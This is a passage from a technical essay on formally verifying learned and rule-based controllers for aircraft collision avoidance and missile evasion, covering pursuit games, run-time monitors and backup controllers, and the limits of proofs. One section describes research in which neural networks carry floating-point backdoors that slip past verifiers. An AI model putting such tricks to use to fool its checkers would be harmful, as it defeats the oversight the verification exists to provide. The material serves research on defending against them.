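Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, changed the earlier ACAS X proofs in this way. They treat an encounter as a game, much as the earlier work on realizability does with a specification. The aircraft with ACAS X wins if no near collision ever occurs, and the intruder may act in any way within its limits. The proof needs a winning strategy, which here is a rule for the aircraft's vertical acceleration.

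In one version the intruder can change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a limit *c*. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the aircraft cannot react to it. The winning strategy is to assume the worst case and accelerate at *a* + *c*, where *a* is the acceleration that compliance with an advisory normally requires. Even if the intruder accelerates at *c* in the same direction, the aircraft's acceleration relative to it is still *a*. The safe regions for an intruder in straight flight therefore apply unchanged, with the climb rate measured relative to the intruder.

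Cleaveland and colleagues let the opponent choose the advisory too, from all those the safe region allows, so the proof covers every permitted advisory and not just the best one. Another version lets the intruder change how fast it approaches horizontally, and the most elaborate one allows advisories that are safe only because a later advisory can still correct them.

The strategy works only if the aircraft can accelerate at *a* + *c*. With ACAS X's usual acceleration of *g*/4 and an intruder limited to *g*/8, the aircraft needs 3*g*/8, which an airliner might manage. No crewed fighter meets the condition against a missile that can pull 40 *g*. The proof also covers only one intruder.

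### When the threat pursues

An evasion component has to work against a threat that responds to each of its moves and is usually faster and more agile than the aircraft. A proof therefore needs a stronger kind of invariant. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the aircraft must have a command that preserves it, whatever the pursuer does next.

The largest such invariant can be found by working backwards from the states in which the pursuer has hit the aircraft. The algorithm starts with these states and repeatedly adds every state in which, whichever available command the aircraft chooses, the pursuer has a move that leads into the set. When no more states can be added, the set contains every state from which the aircraft cannot escape. From any other state, the aircraft can survive if it chooses its commands well.

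To check a particular component, an engineer runs the same computation with only the command that component would give. This restriction can only add losing states. Any added states are due to the component, since the aircraft would have survived there with a better one. Separating these states from the original losing states supplies the condition missing from the path version of the rule about a second threat, which now requires the aircraft to keep its distance from every threat whenever it starts in a state with an escape.

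Pursuit-evasion theory has studied such games since the mid-twentieth century. In the "homicidal chauffeur", which *Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (2025) lists among the classical examples, a fast car that cannot turn sharply chases a slower pedestrian who can. An aircraft that turns hard just before a missile arrives is in much the same position as the pedestrian. *Minimum-Time Escape from the Conic Field of View of a Reeds-Shepp Pursuer* (2026) computes a barrier, the boundary between escape and capture, for a related game in which the evader tries to leave the pursuer's cone-shaped field of view. On one side of the barrier the evader gets out in a time the theory can calculate, and on the other the pursuer can keep it in view forever.

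An aircraft that could escape either of two pursuers alone may be unable to escape both. Suppose two missiles start 13 km from the aircraft, one to the north and one to the south. Each flies at 900 metres per second for 20 seconds, and for simplicity there is no limit on how sharply it can turn. The aircraft flies at 300 metres per second. It can escape the northern missile alone by flying south. The missile gains 600 metres per second, or 12 km in 20 seconds, and falls 1 km short.

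With both missiles in the air, no manoeuvre avoids both. Each missile can match the aircraft's sideways motion and use the rest of its speed to close in. If the aircraft flies east or west, each gap shrinks by √(900² − 300²), or about 849 metres per second. If it flies towards one missile, the gap to that missile shrinks by 1,200 metres per second and the other by 600. On any heading, the two gaps together shrink by at least 1,697 metres per second. They total 26 km at the start, so at least one missile hits within 16 seconds, however often the aircraft turns. Real missiles have limited turning ability, which may still leave the aircraft a last-second escape.

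*A Family of Switching Pursuit Strategies for a Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Game* (2024) gives an exact condition for another such game. Draw a circle around each pursuer with the capture distance as its radius, and stretch a band around both circles. The pursuers can force a capture if and only if the evader starts inside the band. With pursuers 10 km apart and a capture distance of 1 km, an evader halfway between them loses although it is 4 km outside either circle. (The result must concern pursuers without a decisive speed advantage, since a faster pursuer that could turn freely would win from anywhere.)

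Pursuers faster than the evader also gain from working together. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) describes the mathematician Rufus Isaacs's problem of two fast cutters that cooperate to catch a fugitive ship. In a border-defence game from *Multiple Pursuer Multiple Evader Differential Games* (2019), two cooperating pursuers usually catch an evader farther from the border than one pursuer would.

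These games can be solved exactly because they have few variables and simple motion. A three-dimensional model of two missiles and an aircraft, with speeds, turning limits and remaining flight times, has far more variables, so dividing its state space into cells leads to state explosion.

### Several aircraft at once

Most of the closed-loop proofs above cover two aircraft. With more aircraft, a system responding to one intruder may have to ignore another for a while. Julian and Kochenderfer found that the HorizontalCAS networks can safely ignore an intruder as long as the aircraft could fly straight for another 24 seconds and stay at least 2,000 feet away from it. The researchers could not prove safety with 20 seconds.

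Larger numbers of aircraft are easier to handle when they all cooperate. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, an overview by Platzer's research group, reports proofs for controllers that keep any number of aircraft apart, even when a new one approaches a manoeuvre without information about it. The group also used its tools to find a flaw in a classical roundabout manoeuvre, in which aircraft in conflict circle a common point. The aircraft collide with one fixed choice of the circle.

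Learned policies need a different method, because nobody designed their manoeuvres to fit together. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, check neural-network controllers in pairs. For each pair, they overapproximate the set of relative positions from which the two networks cause a collision one step later. If this set lies inside the collision zone, two agents that start outside the zone never collide, and if this is true of every pair, the whole group is safe.

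Working backwards helps here because forward sets can make safe behaviour appear unsafe. Suppose an agent passes an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. A convex forward set has to contain both routes and everything between them, including the obstacle.

Dong and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a known collision-avoidance algorithm. The networks copied it closely on test data, but the analysis still found positions from which a collision was possible, including some that two million random samples had missed. To test speed only, they also ran the method on ten agents that they had not trained to avoid one another, and each of the 45 pairs took up to about five minutes. The agents move in two dimensions according to simple linear equations.

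Checking pairs is valid here because the networks are fixed and any collision involves just two agents. However, checking pairs does not show whether an aircraft can escape several pursuers at once. In the example with two missiles, the aircraft can escape either one alone, so each pair passes, but the two escapes require opposite headings.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) converts learned policies into decision trees and verifies the trees. A proof about a tree applies to the original network only if the two always choose the same action. They don't need to match if the tree itself controls the aircraft. Marzari and colleagues list multi-agent systems and long sequences of decisions among the open problems in verifying learned policies, and an engagement with several missiles involves both.

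## Guarding an unproved controller with a proved monitor

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can restrict it in flight, an approach called run-time assurance. A monitor predicts whether the next command would take the aircraft out of a safe region, and if so, a simpler backup controller takes over. In Simplex, the best-known design, only the backup and the switching logic need to be proved. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, which runs a complex, highly optimised controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

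Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a more complex main controller does not make the safety proof harder, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they update that controller. This is a considerable advantage for neural networks, which designers may retrain many times. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers still need some confidence in the main controller.

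### What the proof has to cover

As in the VerticalCAS study, an aircraft that has not yet broken any limit may already be unable to avoid breaking one. The safe region therefore contains only states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. Engineers can calculate this region in advance for simple systems. For more complex ones, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight from the current state. It checks that the simulated path obeys every limit and ends in a manoeuvre the aircraft can safely continue, such as a level circle.

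The engineer then has three things to prove:

- **The monitor switches in time.** It has to allow for the interval between checks and for anything the main controller might do before the next one.
- **The backup works from every state in which the monitor may switch.** The safe region must be an invariant under the backup's commands.
- **The switch itself does no harm.** A takeover must not stall the aircraft, overstress it or interrupt a landing.

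A monitor that returns control as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe region may have to take over again a moment later, and the commands then alternate rapidly. Designers can prevent this by "latching" the backup, which means keeping it in control until a stated condition holds.

It can be difficult to prove that the backup works, because a backup that flies well may itself be complex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. For instance, the aircraft can keep the last escape plan that passed the check and fly it whenever a new plan fails. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their design is safe. In one case study, it prevents collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands.

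### How early the monitor must switch

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees towards level ground at 250 metres per second, so it descends 125 metres every second. The backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels at most 1 g of this, leaving at least 4 g to curve the flight path upwards. At constant speed, the radius of the curve is at most 250²/(4 × 9.81), or 1,593 metres, so the aircraft loses at most 1,593 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 213 metres, of height during the pull-up.

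| Stage | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the monitor's next check | 0.1 s | 12.5 m |
| Controls respond | 0.4 s | 50 m |
| Roll to wings level | 1.0 s | 125 m |
| Pull up to level flight | 3.3 s | 213 m |
| Total | 4.8 s | about 400 m |

The backup must therefore take over if the aircraft is below about 400 metres at any check. If the designer left the roll out of the calculation, the monitor would not switch to the backup until 275 metres, and the aircraft would hit the ground during the pull-up.

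The main controller can also steepen the dive before the next check. If it can add 2 degrees in a tenth of a second, the monitor has to allow for a 32-degree dive, which needs about 440 metres. Speed matters even more, because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. At 350 metres per second, the original 30-degree dive needs about 680 metres. These figures don't include the extra height needed to cover errors in the terrain map and the measured altitude.

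### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16 pilots in this way since 2014. It compares the predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map. If the path would hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS does not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It also has to detect failures in its own inputs, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

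In 1995, researchers asked pilots to dive at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to determine when a takeover would come too early. Based on the results, the developers accepted takeovers no more than 1.5 seconds before recovery would become impossible. In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 190 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the monitor could add that much margin for map and altitude errors without taking over earlier than pilots would accept.

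The evidence for Auto GCAS comes from flight tests. By the end of development in 2010, it had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. If those recoveries were a random sample of the ones needed in service, the failure rate would be below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. Auto GCAS started its recovery at 8,760 feet, in a 55-degree dive at 652 knots, according to the aviation site Fighter Sweep. Shapiro puts the lowest point at just under 4,400 feet, so the aircraft lost nearly 4,400 feet in the recovery. The formula in the example gives a reasonably close figure of about 4,000 feet for the pull-up alone.

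Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. This record shows that a simple monitor can rescue a fighter when a much more complicated controller, here a human pilot, fails. But terrain is fixed and mapped, whereas a missile-evasion monitor would have to predict what an opponent will do.

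### Protections on the X-62A

When AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, the aircraft still had a protection system from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, the system's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

The trips let engineers change the AI without a new safety analysis each time. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that its team could update an agent and fly it again within hours. In under a year, the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, and progressed to dogfights within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16.

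The programme manager told reporters that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the preparatory flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it shows little about how reliably a pilot could rescue the aircraft from a bad agent. An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot, so software would have to complete the recovery.

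The safety filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A in September 2024 has such a software backup, a level 180-degree turn. Instead of switching abruptly, the filter blends the two commands:

*u* = (1 − *λ*) *u*(pilot) + *λ* *u*(backup),

where *λ* rises from nearly 0 deep inside the safe region to 1 at its edge. A blend is not safe in itself, since the average of a left turn and an equal right turn is straight ahead. The proof works because the backup has full control at the edge.

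The filter passed all 14 test points over five flights while supervising a human pilot. The flights also revealed shortcomings in its simplified aircraft model. The g-load briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude floor while the pilot pushed against the filter.

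### Shields for learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a monitor that blocks unsafe actions is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to compute one automatically from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. As in the pursuit games, the algorithm finds every state from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the environment does. The shield permits all actions that are certain to lead to another such state. It can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. For the eight-heading aircraft, it would remove any heading that could let the threats trap the aircraft later, even if that heading points well away from them now.

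This shield blocks no more than the model requires, but it needs a finite model. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a method that handles continuous motion. REVEL combines a neural network with a piecewise-linear backup controller and an invariant for that backup. At each step, the monitor computes every state that the network's command could lead to. The system follows the network if all of those states lie inside the invariant, and otherwise follows the backup.

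The system starts inside the invariant, the monitor accepts a network command only if that command keeps the system there, and the verifier has proved that the backup always keeps it there too. The system therefore never leaves the invariant, and its safety does not depend on verifying the network.

### When the ground and a missile demand opposite manoeuvres

Two monitors that are each correct can still interfere with each other. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed test in which a neural network flies in formation with another aircraft. A filter prevents collisions, while separate safety trips can switch off the network and the filter together. If the filter's avoidance turn were hard enough to set off a trip, the aircraft would lose its collision protection mid-turn. The filter's manoeuvres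 must therefore stay within the trips' limits.

The conflict between terrain and a missile is harder to remove. Suppose an aircraft can dodge an incoming missile only by a dive that uses 800 metres of height, including the pull-up. At 2,000 metres, it can dive safely. At 500 metres, the ground monitor raises no alarm because the aircraft can climb, and a separate missile monitor raises none because the aircraft can dive. But no single manoeuvre avoids both the ground and the missile.

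If a priority rule puts the ground monitor first, the proof about the ground still holds, but the proof about the missile applies only while the ground monitor is inactive. During the 4.8-second recovery in the timing example, a missile closing at 600 metres per second covers 2.9 km, so any missile closer than this arrives during a manoeuvre not designed to evade it. An enemy who knows that the backup always rolls level and pulls 5 g can also predict the flight path. Without latching, the two controllers may alternate between climbing and diving until the missile arrives.

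A better solution is to compute a joint safe region, containing only states from which a single course of action avoids both dangers. In the example, the aircraft would have to stay above 800 metres, plus a margin, wherever it might meet such a missile. Singletary and colleagues used a joint region for fixed limits. Their level turn keeps the aircraft away from both the altitude limits and the edge of its permitted airspace, and the filter checks all these limits along the same predicted path. They suggest extending the filter to avoid other aircraft by giving it an evasive backup manoeuvre. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also combines collision avoidance and airspace limits in one filter.

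One fixed manoeuvre is unlikely to work against every missile, but a monitor can test several. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16's experimental system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. They also describe a common rule, in which the monitor waits until only one safe manoeuvre is left and then uses it. A joint monitor would simulate each manoeuvre to check whether it avoids both the ground and the missile.

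If separate teams build the two monitors, they can instead agree on a contract, as in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). The contract might guarantee that the ground monitor will not intervene above 600 metres, provided that the evasion controller never exceeds a 30-degree dive or 250 metres per second. The evasion controller could then plan manoeuvres that use all the space above 600 metres.

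A joint region may rule out low flying, which helps an aircraft hide from radar. If an enemy fires while the aircraft is outside the region, no backup is safe against both dangers, so the guarantee no longer holds and the designer can only choose the lesser risk. Hitting the ground is usually fatal and a missile may miss, so a climb is often the better choice. However, the ground monitor's margin includes an allowance for map errors, and a dive that uses up part of that allowance will usually still clear the ground. Auto GCAS offers pilots a similar trade-off through a setting for low-level flying that reduces both the margins and the protection. Claims about such choices are probabilistic, like the guarantees sought in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

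### The cost of frequent takeovers

A backup that often takes over can keep the aircraft safe but ruin its mission. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Their group at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a formally verified backup for avoiding other aircraft, and recognised that the backup and the main controller could block each other's progress. Unnecessary takeovers also reduce pilots' trust. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In combat, an enemy could provoke takeovers, for instance by forcing the aircraft low.

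One reply is to intervene later and more gently, as with the 1.5-second criterion and the blended commands. But a later takeover leaves less room for error, and the X-62A's designers accepted the bobbing near the altitude floor because a firmer filter would have left the pilot with less control.

Another is to train the controller with the shield in place, so that it learns to avoid situations that trigger a takeover. Anderson and colleagues found that a fixed shield can hold back learning, partly because the network learns nothing useful from steps where the backup acts. REVEL therefore improves the backup during training and verifies each new version. In their experiments, it produced better controllers than training with a fixed shield.

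Kouskoulas and colleagues responded by returning to proofs about the network itself. They trained small networks to avoid aircraft collisions and used safeable states, as in the VerticalCAS study, to reduce the inputs to check. If a verifier proves that such a network keeps the aircraft in the safe region from a given set of starting states, a monitor that uses the same region and aircraft model will never need to take over on flights that start in those states.

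## What a proof guarantees, premise by premise

Suppose a model checker has examined every input to an evasion component and found no violation of the heading rule. An engineer who concludes that the aircraft will never turn into a missile relies on six premises:

1. The model matches the code that runs on the aircraft.
2. The inputs describe the real threats.
3. The environment model covers everything that can happen.
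4. The specification expresses what the designers meant.
5. The tool made no mistake.
6. The component has not changed since the proof.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each held independently with 95% probability, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. Nobody has measured such probabilities for an evasion component, and an enemy would target the weakest premise anyway.

### The model matches the running code

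Engineers often have to translate a designer's model before a model checker can read it. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, give an example from the software that points a small satellite. An industrial model checker could not load the full satellite model, and it could load the 1,142-block pointing controller only after engineers had replaced 19 blocks of custom code by hand. The engineers compared the old and new blocks on generated inputs. Any proof about the controller therefore covers all inputs to the modified version, but only tests support the claim that this version behaves like the original.

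Even when the translation is correct, rounding can make the running network behave differently from the verified one. Most neural-network verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 when the computer works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format keeps. In 64-bit arithmetic, or if the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Graphics processors reorder sums for speed, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

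*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used such errors to find inputs on which two verifiers were wrong. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used the errors to build a backdoor into a network that classifies handwritten digits. They added a few units that compute a sum like the one above and switch the network to wrong answers when the result indicates a particular kind of machine. One version classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The behaviour of another depended on the software library, the processor or the number of images it processed at once.

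Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers, and none detected the 64-bit/32-bit backdoor or the most difficult of the three that depend on the order of a sum, though the latter never activated on any machine they tried. An evasion network with a backdoor like these could pass every check on a workstation but turn towards missiles when run on the aircraft's own computer.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that an honestly trained network is in much less danger. Murray examined a verifier that approves an image if no small change to it can alter the network's answer. The verifier has a formal correctness proof and does its own calculations exactly. On three ordinary networks, Murray's search found no test image that the verifier had wrongly approved for changes of the usual size. Wrong approvals appeared only for changes of about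 two millionths or less.

Murray then tampered with the networks. In the digit network, he added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they increase the rounding error about a millionfold. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them wrongly. For a network that classifies colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the approvals were wrong. An inspector who listed the coefficients would notice a constant of a million, but a subtler attack might be harder to see.

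Rounding can also matter without sabotage when a property holds with no margin. In the four-rule example on how hard to turn, an output of 0.8 for a near and fast missile gives a command of exactly 0.5, the required minimum, at one point. The aircraft's computer may produce a number just below that. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a standard network function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A threat score proved never to fall as a missile approaches could therefore still fall in its last digit.

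The simplest remedy is to require a margin. With the original output of 0.9, the command never falls below 0.5375, and rounding errors in so short a formula cannot add up to the margin of 0.0375. For networks, Murray built a verifier that calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires a margin at least that large. It rejected every wrongly approved case that his search had found, and it still takes only milliseconds per image. The theory behind it has a computer-checked proof, but Murray ran a separate, unverified Python program, so the verifier has the same gap between model and code.

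Szász and colleagues expect verifiers will have to assume a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations, and follow both exactly. That suits an aircraft better than a data centre, because the aircraft's manufacturer chooses its computer. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) instead proposes building hardware that calculates with real numbers, so that the network on board would match the one in the proof. That work is at an early stage.

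### The inputs describe the real threats

The heading rule begins "for every threat", but a decision component receives only the sensor software's estimates, called tracks. If the sensors miss a missile, it has no track, and the component can steer the aircraft straight into it without breaking the rule. Cook and colleagues' drones collided in much this way, after turning until neither could see the other. Suppose the sensors have a 98% chance of detecting each missile in time, independently of the others. Against two missiles, they detect both about 96% of the time, and in the remaining cases the proof does not cover at least one of the missiles.

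False tracks can do as much harm as missing ones. Suppose one real missile approaches from a bearing of 22.5 degrees. The component that picks the heading farthest from all threats would choose 180 or 225, almost directly away. Suppose the enemy then uses decoys or jamming to create three false tracks, at bearings of 112.5, 202.5 and 292.5 degrees. Each of the eight headings is now 22.5 degrees from the nearest track, so all eight tie. If the tie-breaking rule favours heading 0, the aircraft turns to within 22.5 degrees of the real missile. The conditional version of the heading rule still holds, because no heading avoids every track.

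The sensor software can also attach a track to the wrong object. Suppose the aircraft has dodged one missile, and the component has marked that missile's track as spent. A second missile passes close to the first, and the sensor software adds the second missile's measurements to the old track. The component keeps ignoring that track, although it now represents a live missile.

Engineers can put some errors into the model, as they do when they widen the required angle to allow for bearing errors. For confused identities, they can require a safe command under every plausible matching of tracks to objects. Software can also check sensor data before the component uses it. Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, recommends checks that assess the health of sensors and block missing or corrupted data. (Camacho works for Parasoft, which sells software-testing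 tools.)

A good decoy, however, produces data that are complete and uncorrupted. If the component treats every track as a live missile, three decoys can leave the aircraft with no escape, but if it dismisses doubtful tracks, it may dismiss a real missile. Flight tests can measure how often the sensors make each mistake, but only against the jammers and decoys the testers have.

### The environment model covers what happens

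A component often meets its specification only under conditions that nobody wrote down. In Gaaloul and colleagues' study, one requirement for a satellite controller was that it command almost no torque when the satellite already points the right way. The model checker found violations, but the controller was not at fault. The engineers then worked out a condition on the inputs, a formula with ten terms, and the violations came from combinations of spin and wheel speed outside it. The requirement held once the inputs obeyed such a condition.

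In that case a missing assumption led to false alarms. A wrong assumption is more dangerous because it can lead to a false proof. In the earlier pursuit example, the aircraft outruns a single missile that flies at 900 metres per second for 20 seconds. If the missile flies at 950 metres per second instead, or for 22 seconds, it hits. The escape proof is correct for the first missile but doesn't cover the other two, and an enemy has good reason to keep an improved motor secret.

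An enemy can also exploit an assumption without a new weapon. If the proof covers up to three threats, the enemy can send four, and if it assumes at least ten seconds' warning, the enemy can fire from close enough to give less.

Engineers can search for all the conditions under which a proof succeeds instead of assuming one kind of missile. Gaaloul and colleagues automated this. Their program runs many tests and uses an evolutionary search to look for a formula that separates the inputs that passed from those that failed. A model checker then tries to prove the requirement for all inputs that satisfy the formula. The method found a provable condition in 31 of 32 cases, most of them from models published by Lockheed Martin. But the more precisely a formula described the safe inputs, the less often the model checker could finish the proof, so engineers may have to accept a narrower condition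 than the true one.

For evasion, the result would be a map of the missile speeds, ranges and flight times for which escape is certain. Mission planners could compare it with what they know of enemy weapons, and a monitor could warn when a missile flies faster than the speed assumed in the proof. The map would be just as useful to the enemy. Engineers can also compare the environment model with flight simulation, as Webster and colleagues did, but the model and the simulation may both rely on the same intelligence about the missile.

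### The specification expresses what the designers meant

Suppose a missile approaches from the west while a wingman flies 300 metres to the east. The component turns the aircraft due east, directly away from the missile and into the wingman. The heading rule applies only to threats, so the model checker reports no violation. A similar gap in the rules allowed the StarCraft tank to kill a friendly marine with a permitted shot.

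Engineers can look for gaps in a specification by checking deliberately faulty components against it, much as Arnett and colleagues planted a fault to test their query. An engineer might write one component that turns into wingmen, another that flies at the nearest missile whenever four surround the aircraft, and a third that flees from a lone drone until the fuel runs out. All three satisfy the conditional heading rule, so the engineer has at least three requirements to add. Pilots can also review manoeuvres that the solver produces as examples of permitted behaviour.

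Such a search has no natural end, since engineers can only plant the faults they think of. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who led the US operational test team for the F-35, made a similar point about rule-based systems. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a set of briefing slides, describes their verification as "straightforward" but their validation as "unbounded".

### The tool made no mistake

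Neural-network verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and they contain bugs. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every query in a set on vision transformers. The proofs turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver it used. As with ACT's proofs in 2026, no other tool had found a counterexample that could expose an error.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether verifiers report false proofs. It uses 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 chosen inputs but correct ones nearby, so that the usual quick searches miss the errors. A verifier that reports a proof covering one of these inputs must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition.

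Tools can also disagree without a bug. To allow for rounding, the competition used to accept counterexamples that met the specification only approximately. According to Ladner and colleagues, one tool could then prove a property while another found a counterexample to a slightly looser version, and the organisers could count both answers as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it satisfies the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network themselves.

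A more general remedy is to make the tool justify its answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof that no counterexample exists needs a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. The bank-angle example from the opening section has a short one. The formula was *b* = 40 − 2*d* + 0.04*v*, with *d* at least 5 and *v* at most 1,400, and the solver had to rule out *b* > 90. The certificate consists of two multipliers, 2 for the limit on *d* and 0.04 for the limit on *v*:

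2*d* ≥ 10 and 0.04*v* ≤ 56, so *b* ≤ 40 − 10 + 56 = 86.

The checker multiplies, adds and confirms that 86 is less than 90. It can do this without any record of how the solver found the multipliers. When a verifier splits a query into cases, as in the two-unit network, the certificate becomes a tree with a list of multipliers for every final case, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains.

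The checker must itself be reliable. Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so rounding errors could in principle make it accept an invalid certificate. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of fractions, which a program can check exactly. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural-network verification that has been proved correct, and calls for more verifiers to produce certificates.

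With a sound checker, an engineer no longer has to trust the verifier. But the proof confirms only that the query has no solution. If the engineer encoded the wrong network or the wrong input ranges in the query, the checker will still accept a valid proof for it.

### The component has not changed since the proof

ALPHA can adjust its defensiveness factors during a mission, so a proof made before take-off may not hold for the adjusted controller. The engineer does not have to repeat the proof after every adjustment if the proof covers all the permitted values.

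Suppose a mission factor *f* multiplies the command in the four-rule example. Without the factor, the smallest command for near and fast missiles is 0.5375 and the required minimum is 0.5, so *f* must be at least about 0.93. The largest command at 800 metres per second is 0.4 and the limit is 0.45, so *f* must be at most 1.125. The engineer can treat *f* as an extra input between 0.94 and 1.12, prove both properties once, and add a line of code that keeps *f* in that range.

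The adjusted threat score can still fall as a missile approaches if the adjustment factor changes during the encounter. Suppose a missile closes from 10 km to 9 km and its unadjusted score rises from 0.60 to 0.65, while the factor falls from 1 to 0.9. The adjusted score drops from 0.60 to 0.585, and the aircraft becomes less defensive. The input-output proof is still correct, because a closer missile scores higher for any fixed factor. Ruling out this behavior requires a path property that also limits how fast the factor may change.

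Other changes invalidate different parts of the evidence:

| Change | What engineers must check again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer edits one fuzzy rule | Every property that depends on that fuzzy system | Properties of unconnected branches |
| Engineers retrain a network | Every property of that network | Proofs about a separate monitor and backup |
| The aircraft gets a new processor | Rounding errors and timing | Proofs in exact arithmetic |
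| The aircraft carries heavier weapons | Path properties and the monitor's safe region | Input-output properties |
| The enemy fields a faster missile | Path properties | Input-output properties, if the input ranges include the new speed |

A component that keeps learning in flight is the hardest case, since any coefficient may change. Camacho describes a design with two copies, one that flies while the other learns. The learning copy takes over only after it has met preset criteria. For a network the size of ACAS Xu, those criteria could include formal proofs, because a modern verifier needs only minutes. The new copy may still have lost some good behaviour that the criteria don't cover.

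### How certifiers count a proof

Civil certifiers treat a proof as one piece of evidence among many. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, has 71 objectives for planning, requirements, code, tests and records. The full set applies only to software whose failure could be catastrophic. The European version, ED-12C, is identical. The standard is still in use, since EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, offers training in it on its page *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, updated in October 2026.

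DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, allows a manufacturer to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. Its conditions cover several of the six premises. The method must be sound, and the manufacturer must justify every assumption behind the analysis. Some tests on the actual computer are still required, partly because a proof about source code cannot reveal a hardware fault. DO-178C also requires manufacturers to show that a tool is reliable if nobody checks its output. By using a certificate checker, a manufacturer could therefore avoid having to show this for a fast but complicated verifier.

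Neural networks fit DO-178C badly because the standard calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and no single coefficient in a trained network implements a requirement. Fuzzy rules are easier to trace, but if a genetic algorithm chose a rule's output, the engineer still has to explain why that output is right.

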